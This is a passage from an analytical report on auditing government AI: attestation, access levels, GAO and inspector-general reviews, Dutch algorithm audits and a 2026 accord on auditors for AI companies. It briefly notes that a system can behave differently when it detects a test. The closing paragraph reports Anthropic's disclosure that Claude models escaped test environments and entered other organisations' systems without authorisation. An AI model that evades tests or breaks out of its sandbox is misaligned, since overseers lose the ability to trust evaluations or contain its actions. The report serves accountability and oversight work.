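Secure hardware takes fewer resources to provide evidence of which software ran. A trusted execution environment is a walled-off part of a processor that even the computer's administrator should not be able to read or alter. When software starts there, the processor computes a hash of it and signs a report containing the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. This process is called remote attestation.

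*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using hardware attestation for grant reviews. The evidence depends on the security of the chip, an up-to-date list of approved software and trust in the manufacturer. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the provider loads the model into secure hardware, the auditor adds the test code and data, and the signed results go into a public registry. Neither party has to reveal its secrets to the other.

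The hardware is on sale, but agencies cannot yet get this evidence from every AI service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant product because its protected area is on the AI chip itself, but argues that the technology needs more research before regulators can rely on it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon both sell protected computing, but the standard interfaces to their AI services do not provide proof that a given answer was produced on it. An agency that wants such proof may therefore have to run the model itself or negotiate for the proof in its contract.

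Attestation identifies the software but does not test its quality or its data. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that secure hardware will run whatever code it receives. Fully attested targeting software would still have reported the school in Minab as a naval facility if it had read the old database entry.

Unlike these techniques, auditors cleared to see classified or confidential material can read the secret rule and judge whether it is lawful, or look at the satellite pictures and see that they show a sports field. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team see the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, though the public then has to trust the auditors' account of what they saw.

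Cryptographic commitments can help an auditor detect altered records. A headquarters could publish a daily commitment to its strike files, and a cleared auditor could later choose files at random and check them against the published commitments. If they matched, she would know that nobody had altered those files since the commitments were published, and the public would learn nothing about the targets. She would still need munitions records to find strikes that had no file.

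### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What she cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether a policy exists and conflicts with the law or with itself | Whether anyone follows it |
| Queries to the system | How it responds to the requests tried | What it did last month, or who approved it |
| Logs and other records | Who requested, approved and performed the recorded actions | Actions and facts missing from every record she holds |
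| Full system, data and staff | Whether the controls can be bypassed and the records match other evidence | Whether anyone is concealing a second system, or what approvers were thinking |

Querying the system provides the weakest evidence for the claims in this section, because a system that refuses a bad order today may have accepted one earlier. A system can also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions inspections.

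To check whether a contracting officer approved the termination of a contract, an auditor would learn more from a year of the agency's logs than from full access to the AI model's internal workings. That access could help explain why the model recommended the termination, but the model's workings contain no information about whether the officer approved it.

The usual labels for an auditor's access can be misleading. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to logs, prompts and records of the tools an agent used, but not to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it to mean limited access to those internals. A vendor could therefore promise "grey-box access" and provide no logs, so a contract should name the records the auditor must receive.

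Audits also differ in how far they rely on the organisation's own statements. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI companies, which fit agencies fairly well. At the lowest level, an audit lasts a few weeks and auditors accept most of the company's statements. They can find glaring gaps between policies and documents, but not deliberate concealment. At the next level, an audit takes months, and auditors repeat some of the company's tests and interview staff, which can reveal that practice differs from policy. The two highest levels are meant to detect deception through measures such as unannounced inspections and continuous monitoring. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that neither was feasible yet, though both might become so in 2027 with enough investment.

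An agency's choice of documents can also determine what an audit finds. An auditor who received only the government's first record in the humanities grants case could honestly have reported finding no evidence that AI was involved. An audit report should therefore state who selected the documents.

### When the rules were followed and the decision was still wrong

Agent 12's cancellation of the printer contract would pass all four tests, although five of the printers were still in use. Critics of compliance audits are right that correct procedure is weak evidence of a good decision, as with the VA's terminations.

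In reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. A rule that favours suppliers with 20 years of federal contracts could be fixed in advance, applied identically to everyone and verified with a zero-knowledge proof, and still shut out firms that faced discrimination 20 years ago.

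An auditor should also check outcomes. For example, an agency might claim that fewer than 2% of the contracts it cancelled last year covered services that staff still needed. The auditor would take a random sample of 300 cancellations and ask the people who used each service. If 12 of the cancellations were mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 4%, and the true rate would probably be between about 2% and 7%. The auditor and the agency should agree beforehand on what "needed" means, so that they don't dispute it afterwards. To test for discrimination, the auditor would compare results between groups of applicants and investigate any large difference.

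Outcome audits are slower and can also miss errors if they cover only actions that were carried out. Checking completed cancellations does not reveal wasteful contracts that the AI tool failed to flag, and checking approved grants does not reveal good applications that it rejected. The sample therefore has to include recommendations that officials refused and cases where the system recommended nothing.

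A compliance audit can establish who made the decision to cut a programme or contract. The judge overturned the humanities grant terminations partly because of who had decided on them. An auditor cannot determine from a sample whether an agency should be cutting diversity programmes or repair contracts at all, because that is a political question and sometimes a legal one.

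## What have audits of government AI found, and who is allowed to look?

Official audits of government AI have mostly examined policies, staffing and contracts. Several found weak oversight, but auditors have rarely traced a recommended action to the person who approved it. The bodies that could do so differ in how independent they are, what secret material they can see, and whether they can force an agency to make changes.

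### Who can examine what

| Body | Independence | Access to classified systems | Power to compel a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Works for Congress; its head serves a 15-year term | Yes, through cleared staff, with gaps for intelligence | None; it makes recommendations |
| Inspectors general | Work inside the agency; the president can dismiss them | Yes, but the defense secretary can stop a Pentagon inquiry | None; they make recommendations and refer crimes to prosecutors |
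| Congress | Separate from the agencies, but the majority party runs its committees | Yes, for some committees | Strong, through laws and budgets |
| Federal courts | Judges serve for life | Limited; the government can claim state secrets | Strong, but only in a case that someone brings |
| European data-protection authorities | Independent by law | Usually none, since EU data law excludes national security | Strong; they can ban a use of personal data |
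| Hired private auditors | The client chooses and pays them | Only with clearance and the client's consent | None, unless a contract or law provides it |

GAO can sue an agency for withholding records, unless the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Military target files rely heavily on intelligence, so this exception could matter in an audit of strikes. Agencies carry out roughly 70% of GAO's recommendations within four years, even though they don't have to. For example, GAO asked the Pentagon in 2022 for a more complete AI strategy. The department's 2023 strategy adopted principles from GAO's framework for accountable AI, and GAO counted the recommendation as met.

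Inspectors general have a legal right to their agency's records and know its staff and systems well, but their jobs are less secure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those at the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). That September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but the judge did not reinstate them.

Congress can subpoena documents, but this normally takes the support of a committee's chair or majority. Members without that support can write letters, which an agency may ignore. The VA gave no briefings to the two senators who asked about its cancelled contracts, according to their letter as quoted by ProPublica.

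Courts can order both disclosure and a remedy, as the humanities grants ruling showed, but they are much less likely to examine a military strike. The owners of a Sudanese medicine factory sued over a 1998 US missile attack that they said rested on false intelligence. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case without deciding whether the intelligence was right, because it considered the decision to attack a matter for the president and Congress. Families of the children killed in Minab would probably face the same obstacle in an American court.

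US federal agencies have no overseer equivalent to Europe's data-protection authorities. In December 2021 the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million, partly for using applicants' nationality in software that marked childcare benefit claims as risky. A fine on a government department only moves public money from one part of government to another, so the power to stop the data processing is probably more useful.

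### The Pentagon's responsible AI programme

GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), published on 14 October, examines how the Defense Department applies its policy on Responsible AI. In 2021 the department added six tenets to its ethical principles for AI, on subjects such as governance and training. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort". The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies are supposed to carry it out.

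GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

- Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets.
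- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment; the other seven said someone would.
- Six said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not.
- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.

The six projects that had identified risks may well be in better shape than the four that had not, because a team that looks for risks in a military AI system will nearly always find some. The tenets are also weaker than rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR for *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they come from a memo, not a department instruction, and that some projects were at an early stage.

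In 2023 the department authorised ten Responsible AI positions in CDAO, including an AI ethicist, but it had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April 2026, four years into the plan, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the report, adds that the council still has no charter, and that officials from four components had problems during that period that they thought collaboration would have eased. The Marine Corps reported that it could not use the department's Responsible AI tools on classified systems. The Air Force complained that vendors revealed too little about the data and algorithms in their models. For an auditor of targeting software, the Marine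 Corps and Air Force problems are probably more serious than the missed meetings, because they affect what anyone can check.

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and deal with its staffing needs. The department agreed by email. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication, so its record on earlier advice is a better guide to whether it will act. In December 2023 GAO found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce, and its recommendations on this were still open in May 2026. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

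The review covers policies, plans and staffing. GAO did not trace a sample of recommended actions to their approvals, so the report cannot show whether an officer approved a bad target or lacked the authority to approve it. The survey also depends on what officials chose to report. Their admissions that they don't know about monitoring are fairly believable, but their promises to monitor may turn out to be wrong.

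The ten projects GAO sampled are also a small share of the department's AI uses. CDAO had counted 378 by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher, and GAO warned that its sample could not represent them. The survey closed on 14 August 2025, before the department opened GenAI.mil, its staff built hundreds of thousands of agents, and the war with Iran began. Outsiders cannot easily learn about the uses it missed, because the Defense Department is exempt from the rule that makes agencies submit inventories of their AI uses, as GAO notes elsewhere.

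### AI purchases, and one system in detail

An agency's contracts affect what anyone can audit later, because a vendor may have to provide only the tests and records that its contract specifies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examines 13 purchases: four each at Defense and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs, and two at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. GAO staff read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the Defense cases by reviewing a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, which an outside researcher could not have done.

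The terms on which an agency buys AI can limit its ability to test the software or share its output. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted AI to help communities write plans for natural disasters. It ordered the software through an existing contract to meet its deadlines, and officials said this meant they could not require the vendor to test it after the award. The agency also could not share the output of a damage-assessment tool with other federal and state bodies because it had not bought the necessary data rights.

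Agencies sometimes acquire AI they did not ask for. The General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that the agency had not listed as a requirement. GAO warns that agencies that accept such additions without AI terms in the contract risk unexpected costs and "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability. An auditor who searched only for contracts with "AI" in the title would miss these additions.

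The Pentagon also bought AI through agreements that mostly fall outside the normal purchasing rules, including four with leading AI companies in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. These agreements are faster and more flexible, but GAO had found that they can reduce accountability and transparency.

GAO's main conclusion was that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, so one agency could easily repeat another's mistake. All four agreed to change their policies. The review was again about process. GAO examined how agencies bought the systems and did not check whether the systems' recommendations led to proper decisions.

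GAO examined a single system in more depth in an earlier audit. Homeland Security used the system to detect personal information in cyber-security data. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* reports that the department had fully implemented four of 11 key practices and partly implemented five. It had not documented where the system's development data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable. An audit of one system can therefore find faults that a department-wide survey would miss, although this one measured the department's practices more than the system's individual outputs.

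### What inspectors general found

In June 2025, the senators asked the VA's inspector general to review the contract cancellations and their effects on veterans. They also objected to the use of AI, which they wrote "adds an entire new level of unease" (quoted by Government Executive (2025)). The inspector general published the report, which lists 435 terminations, 15 months after the request, on 22 September 2026.

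The senators got a much better count than the department had given them, but it answers only part of their question. They wanted to know about contracts that the VA had cancelled, reduced, stopped or allowed to expire, and the 435 terminations for convenience leave out those that expired. Mordowanec also reports that VA officials said the terminations had "no negative impact", which is the officials' own assessment. The totals also don't show what part the AI tool played. To establish that, an auditor would have to compare the tool's list with the terminations and then ask each contracting officer what he or she had seen. Heckman reports that some staff had only hours to do hundreds of reviews, so they may not be able to say much.

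The independence of the VA's inspector general, Cheryl Mason, is also in question. The Senate confirmed her in 2025 after Trump dismissed her predecessor, and she had previously advised the VA secretary whose department she now examines. That is a reason to read the report carefully, but her office has criticised the department. In a study from October 2025 to February 2026, it found that the VA had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight. According to FedScoop, the inspector general warned of "risks for patient safety" and a limited ability to monitor errors.

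One of those tools was Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the inspector general's office also uses. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that it helps staff review interview transcripts, questionnaires and other inspection data. This is reasonable if inspectors check its summaries against the originals. Otherwise, the tool's mistakes could end up in the inspection findings.

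The Pentagon's inspector general has also examined CDAO, and made two recommendations in its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* AI governance and acquisition process. By publication CDAO had completed one, and the inspector general listed the other as "resolved", which means that managers have agreed to act or proposed a solution. The inspector general lists a recommendation as "closed" only after verifying the work.

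### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government*. The audit covered nine algorithms in use that affected citizens, ranging from simple rules to more complex models. The auditors compared each with a published list of requirements on governance, data and modelling, privacy, IT security and ethics.

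Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The police used software to predict where and when crimes were likely, but did not check it for bias. The justice ministry's migration directorate and the national office for identity data had hired outside suppliers to develop and run their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. Across the six that fell short, the auditors found risks including biased results, data leaks and unauthorised access.

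A citizen can learn more from the Dutch audit than from the Pentagon survey, because the Dutch auditors named the systems and judged each against the same requirements. They still concentrated on controls, so a passing grade meant that an agency managed its algorithm properly, but did not guarantee that every decision made with it was right.

The government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, and the data-protection authority began coordinating the supervision of algorithms a month later. When the Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations in 2024, they reported 433 AI systems. Only about 5% of these were in the register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. The court can see confidential government records and its members serve until retirement, but, like GAO, it relies on others to act on its findings, in this case ministers and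 parliament.

Another Dutch case shows that an auditor hired by the government can be frank. After journalists reported that most of the students the student finance agency accused of cheating had a migration background, the agency hired the accounting firm PwC to investigate. PwC found in 2024 that the agency's risk profile and checks had indirectly discriminated. The minister apologised, and the government later set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students. PwC had no power to order either response, and both probably resulted more from publication and political pressure than from PwC's contract.

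### Auditors for the AI companies

Six American AI companies have promised to hire their own auditors. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls on a company's models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees the rest.

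The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with Trump's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, says that each company will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they will audit against are due.

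The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" whose reports go to the board committee (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). But the company hires the auditor, so the audit's value will depend on the contract, especially on what it lets the auditor see and publish.

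Auditing a developer also differs from auditing an agency that uses its model. The accord's auditors will examine whether a company can detect dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and whether its models break into systems they were not meant to enter. Even a flawless audit of OpenAI would not have revealed that DOGE's staff were using ChatGPT to choose which humanities grants to end, or that they had no authority to end them. Maven's developer, Palantir, has not signed the accord, and the target database behind the Minab strike belongs to the Pentagon.

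A developer's audit can still help an agency. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. An agency that plans to connect a model to its purchasing system would want to know how often this happens and whether the developer's controls catch it. The agency would then have to test its own permissions, because the developer's auditor has no reason to know which accounts the agency gave the model or which official's warrant covers the orders the model places.
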